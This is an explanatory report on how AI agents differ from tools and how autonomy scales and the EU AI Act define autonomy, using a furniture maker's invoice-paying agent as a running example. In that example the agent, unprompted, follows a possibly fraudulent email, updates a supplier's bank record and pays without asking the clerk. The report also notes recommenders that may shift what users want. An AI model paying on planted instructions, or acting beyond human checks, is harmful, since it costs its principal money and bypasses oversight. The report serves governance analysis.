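# AI autonomy levels and why agents are harder to govern than tools

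## Static systems, tools and agents

An AI agent is a system built on one or more AI models that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with limited direction from people. An example is a program that takes the instruction "book the cheapest refundable flight to Lisbon" and then searches, compares, fills in the forms and pays. A tool-like system, such as a translation program, produces an output on request and leaves the next action to the person who asked. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human involvement. Governance means the laws, company rules and technical controls through which people decide what such systems may do and who is responsible for the results. Many of those controls rely on a person reading an output before anything happens, but an agent may act before anyone has read its output.

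In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent, even among the companies that sell them. OpenAI stresses that agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process. The term may refer to a system that merely calls other software, one that pursues a goal over many steps, or one that adapts over time.

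### The parts and the loop

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a huge set of numbers called weights that are fixed by training and turn input text into output text. On its own, a model can only produce text, so ordinary software around it carries out actions such as opening a file or moving money. Engineers call this software the harness or, as in *The AI Agent Index* (2025), the scaffolding.

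Tool calls connect the model to the harness. The harness gives the model a list of tools with descriptions, such as tools for running a command, searching the web or sending a payment. To use one, the model outputs a short piece of structured text naming the tool and its inputs, and the harness runs the tool. The system's action space is everything it can do through tool calls, given its tools, permissions and credentials.

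Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and the list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a closing message or a tool call. If it returns a call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle of acting and observing the result repeats until the model returns a closing message, and only then does control return to the user. Bolin notes that one turn could contain hundreds of tool calls. The user may see only the request and a closing message such as "I added the file", but the main output is the changes made on the machine.

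This loop can run without human involvement except where someone has written a stop into the harness, such as a request for permission before certain commands or a cap on the number of rounds.

The model's weights don't change while the agent works. The agent keeps what it has learned about the task in the prompt, which grows with every round. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. Anything the agent will need next week must be saved outside the model, in a file of notes or a database that it can search later. "Memory" can mean either the history in the prompt or this external store.

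A system can call tools without being an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which programmers fix the order of the steps in code, from agents, in which the model chooses the order as it runs. A system that calls a model at six points and then sends an email is still a workflow if a programmer fixed the order of those steps.

The developer builds the model or the agent around it, the deployer puts the agent to use, and the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Affected third parties are those affected by the agent's actions who never agreed to deal with it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides the roles differently, into the model developer, the system deployer (who builds and operates the larger system) and the user (who sets it a goal). In its example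 of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI trained the model and hosts it with its tools, another firm wrote the instructions and the interface, and a customer asks for a meeting. OpenAI is the model developer and shares the deployer's role with the other firm, while the customer is both user and principal. In a company, the user and the principal are often different, as when a clerk starts an agent that spends the company's money.

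### One invoice, three systems

Suppose a furniture maker receives a €4,800 invoice from its timber supplier, and the bank account on it differs from the one on file. The invoice could be fraudulent, or the supplier may have changed banks.

In the simplest arrangement, a company's software runs every invoice through a fixed classifier, a model trained on past invoices that gives each new one a suspicion score. When an invoice scores high, a clerk sees a red flag, calls the supplier, and then pays or refuses.

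An assistant does more of the work. The clerk uploads the invoice and asks for a payment order. The model reads off the amount, the due date and the account number, and returns a draft. The clerk checks the draft and decides whether to send it.

The agent has a standing instruction to pay valid supplier invoices on time, and it has access to the mailbox, the accounts and the bank. It finds the invoice, looks up the purchase order and notices the mismatch. The model then determines what happens next. It might ask the clerk, or it might search the mailbox, find a message announcing new bank details, update the supplier's record and pay. Each of those steps looks sensible, but if a fraudster sent the message, the money has gone to the fraudster.

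| Step | With the classifier | With the assistant | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the invoice to look at | Company software, by a fixed rule | Clerk | Agent |
| Judges whether it is sound | Clerk, helped by the score | Clerk | Agent |
| Chooses what to do next | Clerk | Clerk | Agent |
| Prepares the payment | Clerk | Assistant | Agent |
| Releases the money | Clerk | Clerk | Agent, within limits the company set |

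In the last column, the company made only a general decision beforehand, when it granted the access and set the limits, and nobody decided about this specific invoice.

Products of this kind are on the market. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes agents that extract data from invoices, match them against purchase orders and execute payouts, and that ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the payments firms BILL, Visa and Billtrust announced a live pilot in which agents start and complete invoice payments through suppliers' own websites. If "approved" in that title means approved by a person, then a person still decides whether to pay and the agent only makes the payment, which puts the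 pilot somewhere between the assistant and the furniture maker's agent.

### Two contrasts that cross

An agent differs from a tool in that the system, rather than a person, chooses the next action. People who worry about agents often confuse this with the distinction between static and changing systems. A static system's model, tools and stored information do not change, so it still behaves as it did when somebody assessed it. Tools and agents can both be static, and even a tool can change by the hour.

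Monolith, a recommendation system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, keeps training after launch (Liu, Zou and colleagues, *Monolith*, 2022). The system logs what users click and like, pairs each action with the data it held about that user and item, and feeds the result back into training. Updated parameters reach the live service every few minutes. Because the whole model takes up several terabytes, the system sends out only the entries that have changed and refreshes the slower-moving parts less often, so the live model always mixes older and newer parameters. A model approved in the morning will therefore have slightly different parameters by midday. But Monolith does not work through a task as an agent does, since it only ranks videos for the user to choose from.

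Meta, YouTube and Spotify have deployed recommenders that use reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding outcomes (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*). When the reward is engagement over weeks, such a system has an incentive to change what users want as well as predict it. This makes it more agentic than a recommender that only predicts, but much less so than a system that reads a user's mail and pays their bills.

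*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) provides a good example of the opposite case, an agent that acts a great deal and never changes. The paper uses a test in which an agent serves simulated bank customers by talking with them, searching about 700 policy documents, and reading and changing records in a database. The standard agent keeps nothing from one attempt to the next, and its success rate stayed flat over four attempts at each of 97 tasks.

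Tablan and colleagues then gave the same model an external memory, in which it wrote down a rule after each attempt. When the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the agent without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, this rose to 2.6 times. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and the corrections gave the agent the answers to tasks it was about to repeat, so one should not expect gains that large on new problems. Regardless of the size of the gains, the system's behavior changed without any change to the model's weights.

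This seems to be the usual pattern. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most agents built on language models run with frozen weights because retraining is costly and complicated, and they adapt only in memory, if at all. Their tools can also change. Bolin mentions that Codex gets some of its tools from outside servers, which can change the list mid-conversation. Knowing that an agent's model has not changed is therefore only weak assurance about how the agent will behave.

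Distinguishing change from agency helps identify the cause of a governance failure. An approval can become outdated because the system has changed since it was assessed. Monolith has this problem, unlike a memoryless payment agent. If the agent sends money before anyone has reviewed the payment, however, the cause is its agency, and freezing its weights, tools and notes would not help.

### Why a thermostat can count as an agent

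The older definition in computer science is much wider than the one that opens this section. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of what became the field's leading textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through ..." and acting on it through effectors. Effectors are the parts that act, such as hands, motors or, for a program, its screen output.

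A thermostat meets the definition, with the thermometer as its sensor, the switch as its effector and the room as its environment. The definition does not require a system to be complex, to have one action lead to another, or to represent its goal. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a chapter section from another AI textbook, treats the thermostat as an agent whose designer built in its preference for a pleasant room. Russell and Norvig themselves count a clock, which perceives nothing, and a calculator's square-root function as agents. Their list of agent types also includes a system that sorts satellite images and whose only action is to print a category. By that standard, the furniture maker's classifier is an agent too, and the definition no longer separates tools from agents.

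*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* presents the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. The notion was meant to help with design. Once a system is described as a mapping from what it has perceived to what it does, a designer can ask what the best mapping would be. A definition that covers any system is no problem for that purpose, but it makes it hard to write a rule that applies to agents and not to calculators.

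Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, point out that every program is an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. They add the conditions that an agent keeps acting over time, follows its own agenda, and acts in ways that change what it later perceives. A payroll program fails because it runs once and stops, and its output does not normally come back to it as input. The invoice classifier fails for the same reason. The payment agent passes because it can write to a supplier and later read the reply. Franklin and Graesser acknowledge that the thermostat also passes, since it warms the room and then measures the temperature. A feedback loop seems necessary for the kind of agency that worries regulators, but it is not sufficient.

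The word "autonomous" is a second source of confusion. Russell and Norvig use it to mean that a system's own experience determines its behaviour, rather than the knowledge its designer built in. They note in a footnote that others use it for something not under a human's immediate control. The textbook sense is closer to the contrast between static and changing systems. The other sense, which most policy writing adopts, is closer to the contrast between tools and agents. A recommender that updates its model of its users every few minutes has plenty of autonomy in the textbook sense but little in the other.

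Shavit and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which an agentic system takes actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, "without their behavior having been specified in advance". The thermostat fails that last condition because its maker specified everything it will ever do. They treat agency as a matter of degree, with four components: the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, how well the system adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can operate reliably with limited human intervention. The thermostat scores very high on the last and close to zero on the others. They also say that no clear line separates agents from systems such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

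Shavit and colleagues hold that agenticness is conceptually distinct from performance, but three of their four components measure what a system can do, and the fourth contains the word "reliably". A clumsy agent with full access to a company's bank account would therefore count as less agentic than a skilful one, even though it might well be more urgent to control.

### Four characteristics, in degrees

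Chan and colleagues name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination, but they decline to define an agent. Their example is a literature review. A researcher using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the references and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and returns the review, and the researcher no longer specifies which papers to include. The invoice systems show what each characteristic adds and where its boundaries are unclear.

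**Underspecification** is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal set by its operators or designers without being told how. The agent has a lot of it, because "pay valid invoices on time" leaves open what makes an invoice valid and how to find out. The assistant has some, in how it reads a messy document. The classifier has a little, because it learned what a suspicious invoice looks like from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote, but it can only produce a score.

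**Directness of impact** is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human in between. The agent's payments are direct, while the assistant's drafts have no effect until the clerk sends them. As described, the classifier has no direct impact either, but the company could easily connect it to software that blocks every flagged invoice and pays the rest without human review. The model itself would be unchanged, so directness depends on the deployment and can't be determined from the model alone.

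**Goal-directedness** is the degree to which a system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Of the characteristics, this one distinguishes the three systems least well. The classifier was trained on the most precise objective, minimising a count of errors, while the agent works from an English sentence that nobody has quantified. The agent arguably acts as if it were maximising the share of valid invoices paid by the due date, and perhaps Chan and colleagues mean this. The characteristic applies more clearly to systems such as engagement-driven recommenders, where the number is explicit and the system can change it by acting on people.

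**Long-term planning** is the degree to which designers have built or trained a system to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead. The classifier handles each invoice separately. The assistant may carry a correction from one draft into the next. The agent can query an invoice on Tuesday, hold the payment until the warehouse confirms delivery, and pay on Friday, so a mistake on Tuesday affects the later steps.

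Chan and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency and tie autonomy most closely to directness of impact. They observe that many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but do only what they were programmed to do and affect only the product in front of them. On their account, such a robot is highly autonomous but has no agency. Less human involvement does not always make a system harder to govern, and a welding robot in a cage, for example, is a fairly well understood problem.

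Some critics reject talk of AI agency as a myth that hides the people who build these systems and profit from them. Chan and colleagues share this worry but defend the term, arguing that a company that refuses to see agency in its software will not notice how much it has delegated to that software. They insist that humans remain responsible either way, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring even though the employee also acted.

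Agency comes in degrees on this account because each characteristic does, and because a deployer can adjust several of them separately. The furniture maker could require a clerk's approval for payments above €1,000, which would lower directness only for large payments. It could also remove the agent's access to the mailbox, or make the agent follow a checklist, which would make it more like a workflow again. Some researchers want developers to keep AI systems tool-like on purpose. Otherwise, a rule for "agents" needs a threshold somewhere along these scales, which is difficult to set in practice, and the most common response has been to divide the scales into graded levels.

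## Scales of autonomy, from driving to AI agents

Graded scales of autonomy are much older than AI agents. The best-known early one comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how operators control a remote vehicle's arms and sensors during underwater search and recovery, and how that job changes as a computer takes on more of it. The scale lists ten ways of dividing a decision between the operator and the computer.

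In the wording that later became standard, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and reports only if its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the operator.

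The difference between levels 5 and 6 is easy to miss in their definitions. If the furniture maker's clerk is on holiday, a payment waits at level 5 but goes out at level 6.

These levels describe one decision, but most work involves several kinds of activity, and a computer may do only some of them. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore asked which functions to automate as well as how far. They distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The invoice classifier scores high on analysis but carries nothing out, while an agent that only executes payments a person has already approved scores high on carrying out actions but does no analysis. A single number would put both systems somewhere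 in the middle and hide the difference between them.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels of automation by their effect on people, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A clerk who used to enter payments and now watches for rare errors has a different job, and may well be worse at it. Their main criteria were mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary.

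### How the driving levels work

The best-known scale of autonomy is for cars. It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The scale's six levels depend on who does the driving, who takes over when something goes wrong, and the conditions under which the system is meant to work, which SAE calls the operational design domain.

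At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both, while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its operating conditions, but a person has to be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system also deals with its own failures, so nobody needs to stand by. Level 5 is the same without any limit on the conditions.

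SAE International illustrates the difference between Levels 3 and 4 by describing what happens after a fault. At Level 3 the person takes over, and if they don't respond, the car may do something crude, such as stopping in its lane. At Level 4 the system itself brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", even after a complete loss of power.

The level applies to the feature in use rather than the whole car, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip. It reflects the role the designers gave the driver, regardless of what the driver does. Someone who stops watching the road while using a Level 1 feature is still the driver, and the feature is still at Level 1. In the terms used here, the scale describes permitted autonomy, not exercised autonomy. SAE advises against using the term "autonomous".

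A system at a higher level isn't necessarily a better driver. A shuttle that can only circle one campus at walking pace is at Level 4 if it needs nobody standing by, while a car that can handle motorway traffic across a continent is at Level 3 if it needs a standby driver.

### Three scales for AI systems

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to grade progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. It grades capability by breadth and performance. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one beats everybody. It grades autonomy separately, by how people and systems work together, as *Definitional alignment before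 capability alignment* (2026) points out in its comparison of AGI definitions.

Their autonomy scale has six levels:

- **0, no AI:** a person does everything.
- **1, tool:** a person controls the task and automates small parts of it, for example with a grammar checker.
- **2, consultant:** the AI does substantial work, such as summarising a set of documents, but only when someone asks.
- **3, collaborator:** person and AI work as equals and settle the goals between them.
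- **4, expert:** the AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does some of the sub-tasks.
- **5, agent:** the AI is fully autonomous.

Morris and colleagues write that their definition of Level 5 implies a system that acts in an aligned way without continuous oversight and consults people when it should. Reaching this level therefore depends partly on how well an agent behaves. An agent that runs unsupervised and pays fraudsters doesn't qualify, but it doesn't fit any lower level either, because nobody is directing it. Regulators would presumably want a label for that agent more than for any other.

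*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to agents in general. At A.0 a system can act only as its principal dictates. At A.1 it can do a single automated task, and at A.2 a range of tasks while the principal stays engaged and ready to take control. At A.3 it can do most of the work but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do everything in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in the rest. At A.5 it can do everything without oversight or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider A.5 undesirable unless developers have contained the system's effects, aligned it robustly and limited its capabilities.

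The adaptation blurs one of the driving scale's most useful distinctions, which is who handles failures. A Level 4 car handles its own, but an A.4 agent still relies on a principal for situations it can't handle, a role that seems closer to the standby driver in Level 3. Readers who equate A.4 with Level 4 will probably overestimate how well the agent copes when something goes wrong.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the user's role. Its examples date from June 2025.

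| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What control the user keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Helps on demand, while the user plans | Runs the whole workflow; the agent takes no action without a request or approval | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2, collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can edit the agent's work and take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3, consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | Can pause it, comment and request changes, but may be unable to take over or edit directly | Gemini Deep Research |
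| 4, approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs a sign-off | Can approve or reject consequential actions, and specify beforehand which ones need approval | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5, observer | Makes every decision | Can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch | Voyager, which plays Minecraft |

To show that these are design choices, Feng and colleagues take one agent through all five levels with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the level 2 version runs into a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth getting. The level 4 version asks for a password when it finds a login screen and skips articles it still can't access. The level 5 version changes its plan and continues. For the final document, the level 3 version asks what the user wants from the report,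 while the level 4 version picks a format and asks for confirmation.

Level names can mislead anyone comparing scales, because Morris and colleagues name levels after the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues name them after the user's. "Consultant" is level 2 on the Morris scale, where the AI advises the person, and level 3 on the Feng scale, where the person advises the AI. OpenAI's product Operator is at level 2 on the Feng scale, where the user is a collaborator.

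### Grading the invoice agent

Suppose the furniture maker tests its payment agent in four arrangements, with the same model, tools and bank access in each. The table gives the most natural grade for each arrangement on two of the scales, though some are debatable.

| Arrangement | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does all the preparation and the clerk approves every payment | A.3 | Level 4 |
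| The agent pays alone up to €1,000 and asks above that | A.4 | Level 4 |
| The limit stays, but the clerk can follow, edit and take over any payment in progress | A.4 | Level 2 |
| The agent pays any amount, and the company has logs and an off switch | A.5 | Level 5 |

The clerk sees every payment in the first arrangement but only the large ones in the second. This greatly reduces human oversight, but the agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale stays the same because the clerk is an approver in both cases. In the third arrangement, the clerk can also step in, which lowers the agent by two levels on that scale. The agent's level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale doesn't change, since it can still do just as much unaided.

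The scales give different results because they measure different things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mostly measure possible autonomy, which is what a system can do without its principal. Feng and colleagues measure what the design leaves the user able to do, which is closer to permitted autonomy. Neither scale measures exercised autonomy, which in this case is how often the clerk reads a payment before approving it.

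The 2025 AI Agent Index nevertheless treats A.3 as equivalent to level 2. This is reasonable for some products. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use at A.3, and Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, which also operates a computer for its user, at level 2. But the first arrangement in the table is also at A.3, and its clerk can only accept or refuse, which puts it at level 3 or higher under Feng and colleagues' definitions. A rule that applied from level 3 upwards would cover this arrangement under those definitions, but an official who used the Index's conversion would place it at level 2 and leave it out.

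### Does autonomy rise with capability?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a deliberate design decision, separate from an agent's capability and environment. A strong agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended if the task is simple enough. By contrast, they read earlier frameworks, including that of Morris and colleagues, as linking powerful capabilities only to higher levels of autonomy.

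Morris and colleagues list a capability level that "unlocks" each level of autonomy. An AI consultant probably needs Expert performance from a narrow system or Emerging performance, the lowest grade, from a general one. A fully autonomous agent probably needs Exceptional AGI or better. However, they write that capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them", and that low autonomy may remain the better choice for capable systems. In their hypothetical example, fully self-driving cars are common, and people still use ordinary cars to teach learners and hold driving tests.

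The two groups agree that a developer can hold a capable system back, and this happens in practice. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure from the oil company ExxonMobil that grades every system on both capability and permission. The capability grade runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. The permission grade runs from A1 to A5 and is unrelated to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.1 to A.5, despite the similar labels. At A1, people carry out the task themselves and call on the agent for small pieces of it. At A2, the agent only advises. At A3, it acts under supervision, with a safeguard such as approval or the ability to reverse its actions. At A4, people set goals and limits but no longer check the steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

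Reviewers first determine the capability grade, which sets the highest permission grade available. They then assess the risk and choose a lower permission grade if it is unacceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the application needs a redesign.

Zheng and colleagues report on two deployed systems, one of which finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. A supervising agent passes requests to specialised agents that locate a gap, diagnose it and start a repair job. Each specialised agent is only at C3, reasoning in three or four steps, but together they can pursue a goal such as "find and fix data gaps", so the reviewers graded the whole system C4. They allowed it only A3 because an unchecked repair job can corrupt downstream data.

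The other system helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3 and may only advise (A2). A sizing mistake can't be undone once the equipment is down the well, and there is often no independent record to check the system's conclusions against. The data system can have more freedom largely because its mistakes are easier to detect and reverse.

These cases show that a company can separate capability from permission in practice, but not that doing so reduces accidents. Both come from the company that designed the procedure, and Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to test how consistently different reviewers assign the grades.

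The remaining dispute is about the reverse case, a weak agent with a lot of autonomy. Morris and colleagues say a level of capability "unlocks" an arrangement when people could or probably would deploy it successfully at that level. This is a forecast of what will work, and it doesn't stop anyone from setting up an arrangement that won't. Zheng and colleagues rule out such arrangements by tying the highest permission to capability, but that is company policy and binds nobody else. The furniture maker could still let its classifier, which is at C1 at most, release every unflagged payment.

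Feng and colleagues are therefore right that a developer or deployer can give a capable agent little autonomy or a less capable one a lot. But autonomy and capability tend to rise together, as Morris and colleagues say, since every approval takes somebody's time and a deployer has less reason to require it once an agent seldom errs. Even the test Feng and colleagues propose, assisted evaluation, depends partly on capability, because it sets an agent's level by the least help the agent needs to succeed. For governance, the choice of how much autonomy to give an agent deserves more attention than its capability, because a rule can change what the agent is allowed to do without any change in its abilities.

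### What a single number hides

Even a correct autonomy level says little about how much damage an agent could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore grade three further dimensions.

**Efficacy** combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. The agent's impact can be none (it only observes), constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The environment can be simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. A matrix combines the two into an efficacy level from E.1 to E.5, which equals the sum of an impact score (1 for constrained, 2 for intermediate, 3 for comprehensive) and an environment score (0 for simulated, 1 for mediated, 2 for physical). An agent that only observes is E.0 in every environment.

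Adding the two in this way puts comprehensive control of a simulation and constrained control of physical machinery at the same level, E.3, although only the machinery can injure someone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix a heuristic, accept that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses, and suggest speed and reversibility as possible additions.

The payment agent poses a different problem. It has no obvious column, because a bank transfer isn't simulated, doesn't pass through a human intermediary and doesn't move a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel face the same problem with Claude 3.5, which they place mainly in the mediated environment while noting that its requests to other software can affect the world more directly. This gap is serious because most of today's agents act this way.

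**Goal complexity** runs from GC.1, where an agent pursues a single goal directly, to GC.5. At GC.3 an agent can break a goal into parts, and at GC.4 it can balance and sequence many difficult parts. At GC.5 it can also interpret vague objectives and generate its own goals without limit. A rough measure is the number of steps a task needs, or how long it takes a person. The payment agent again fits badly. It can interpret a vague objective, "Pay valid supplier invoices on time", which is a GC.5 ability, but it doesn't generate its own goals. Goal complexity matters for oversight because complex goals are harder to check. Anyone can compare a summary with the original document, but judging a long plan full of trade-offs may take as much expertise as making it.

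**Generality** runs from G.1, a single task such as one board game, to G.5, every cognitive task that people can do. A narrow agent can cause serious harm within its field, but that field's regulator can deal with it, whereas a general agent can carry a single fault into many fields at once.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the four grades into a profile. Their four examples include Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless cars.

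| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 have the same autonomy level but differ on everything else. AlphaGo chooses moves in a board game, while Claude 3.5 can operate a computer. The Waymo car has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four systems but is less general than a 2022 chatbot. Being narrow probably makes it easier to govern, since a transport regulator knows what to test.

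These profiles apply to a particular set-up, and adding a browser or memory changes them. A grade given to "Claude" or "ChatGPT" means little without a list of tools, just as an SAE level means little when given to a make of car.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, of which autonomy is only one. Others include whether its actions are reversible, how many systems it can reach, what it remembers between sessions, and whether it can execute transactions or only read. The framework's user separately picks one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. A score of 3 on any dimension, or a level of 5, puts the agent in the high-risk tier.

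An agent's tier is essentially its worst score. The framework also averages the twelve scores and rates an agent at least medium risk if the average is 1.5 or more, but this never changes the tier. The average can't reach 1.5 unless some dimension scores 2 or more, and a single 2 already means medium risk.

This rule treats the payment agent sensibly. With a €1,000 limit, the agent is at Feng and colleagues' level 4, which on its own suggests medium risk. But its authority to execute transactions scores 3, which puts it in the high tier, and asking for more approvals wouldn't change that. The rule is too blunt for Voyager, which can only play Minecraft. Voyager is at level 5, so its autonomy alone puts it in the same tier as an agent with access to a bank account. This happens because Liu, Saxena and Asthana want to avoid averaging a serious danger away.

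### Operating conditions for a general-purpose agent

The driving scale pairs a feature's level with a defined set of operating conditions, which none of the AI scales fully reproduces. *Operational Design Domain*, a guide from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, states that an accurate description of an automated driving feature needs both its level and its operating domain. A regulator learns very little from "Level 4" without knowing where and when the feature can operate, such as on certain streets, in daylight and without snow.

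For cars, engineers know roughly what belongs in such a description. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* lists restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, along with the traffic and road features that must be present or absent. If these conditions stop holding, the car must get to a safe state by handing control to a driver or reaching a minimal risk condition on its own. ISO's standard *Road Vehicles* (2023) provides a common taxonomy for describing these conditions, so that testers can turn them into test scenarios.

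Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.4 depends on the same idea, since an A.4 agent can do everything "in certain circumstances". Nobody has a good way to specify those circumstances for a general-purpose agent, because its environment consists largely of text that other people write and its users can ask for almost anything. A developer can list the tools an agent may use and the websites it may visit, much as a car company draws a boundary on a map, but listing the situations the agent will understand correctly is far harder.

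An agent may also struggle to detect that it has left its domain. Rain looks different from dry weather to a car's sensors, but a fraudulent message announcing new bank details is designed to look genuine, so the agent is most likely to miss the change in conditions when someone has worked to hide it. Reaching a safe state is difficult too. A car can usually pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through a task may have changed a supplier's record in one system and not in another, or cancelled an old order without placing the new one.

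A narrow agent can still have operating conditions. The furniture maker could restrict its agent to paying known suppliers, at the account on file, when the invoice matches a purchase order and is below a fixed amount. Ordinary software can check each condition without relying on the model's judgement. The €4,800 timber invoice would fail the account check, so the agent would hold the payment. Holding it is a reasonably safe state, because a late fee is much cheaper than a lost payment.

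Such a list works because the company knows what a normal invoice looks like. Feng and colleagues propose a similar approach with autonomy certificates, which would tie an agent's maximum level to stated tools and a stated environment. A general assistant that reads mail, writes code and books travel would need a list like the furniture maker's for every kind of task its user might think of. ISO treats the operating domain of a Level 5 car as unlimited, and a developer who sells an assistant for any task without stating conditions implicitly makes a similar claim.

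## How laws and official guidance define autonomy

Most of the scales above are voluntary and are meant to grade systems by autonomy. Laws and official guidance seldom grade it. They may use autonomy to help decide which software a law covers or which risk category a model belongs in, treat it as something a company should limit, or impose a duty because of it. The same system can therefore count as autonomous under one text and not under another.

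### Which software the AI Act covers

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines an AI system in Article 3(1) as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of ..." and may adapt once it is in use. The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention.

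A system needs very little autonomy to meet the "some degree" standard. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, exclude only systems designed to work entirely under manual human control. A system that needs a person to supply its input still qualifies if it then produces an output that nobody specified exactly.

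All three invoice systems at the furniture maker pass this test. The classifier works out its suspicion score by itself, and the Commission lists fraud detection trained on labelled transactions among its examples of AI systems. The assistant passes because it drafts the payment order without the clerk dictating it. The agent passes too, but the test doesn't take into account that only the agent sends money without a clerk.

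The Act's inference requirement excludes far more software than its autonomy requirement. If the furniture maker had a script that paid every invoice matching a purchase order on its due date, the script would make payments without supervision. The Act still would not cover it, because recital 12 excludes systems that follow rules defined solely by people. The thermostat that counts as an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition is excluded for the same reason. The European Commission writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", because a system's capacity to infer brings about its autonomy. On that reading, any system that infers already has some autonomy, so the autonomy requirement adds almost nothing to the inference requirement.

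Under the inference condition, the Commission also excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, such as one that uses last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast. A crude enough fraud-scoring system might fall outside the Act for this reason, no matter how many payments the company let it release.

The difference between a tool and an agent does appear in the guidelines' discussion of outputs. If software automatically applies a system's recommendation, the European Commission treats that recommendation as a decision, meaning a fully automated process. Connecting the invoice classifier directly to the bank would therefore turn its recommendations into decisions. But the definition covers both recommendations and decisions, so the change doesn't affect whether the Act applies.

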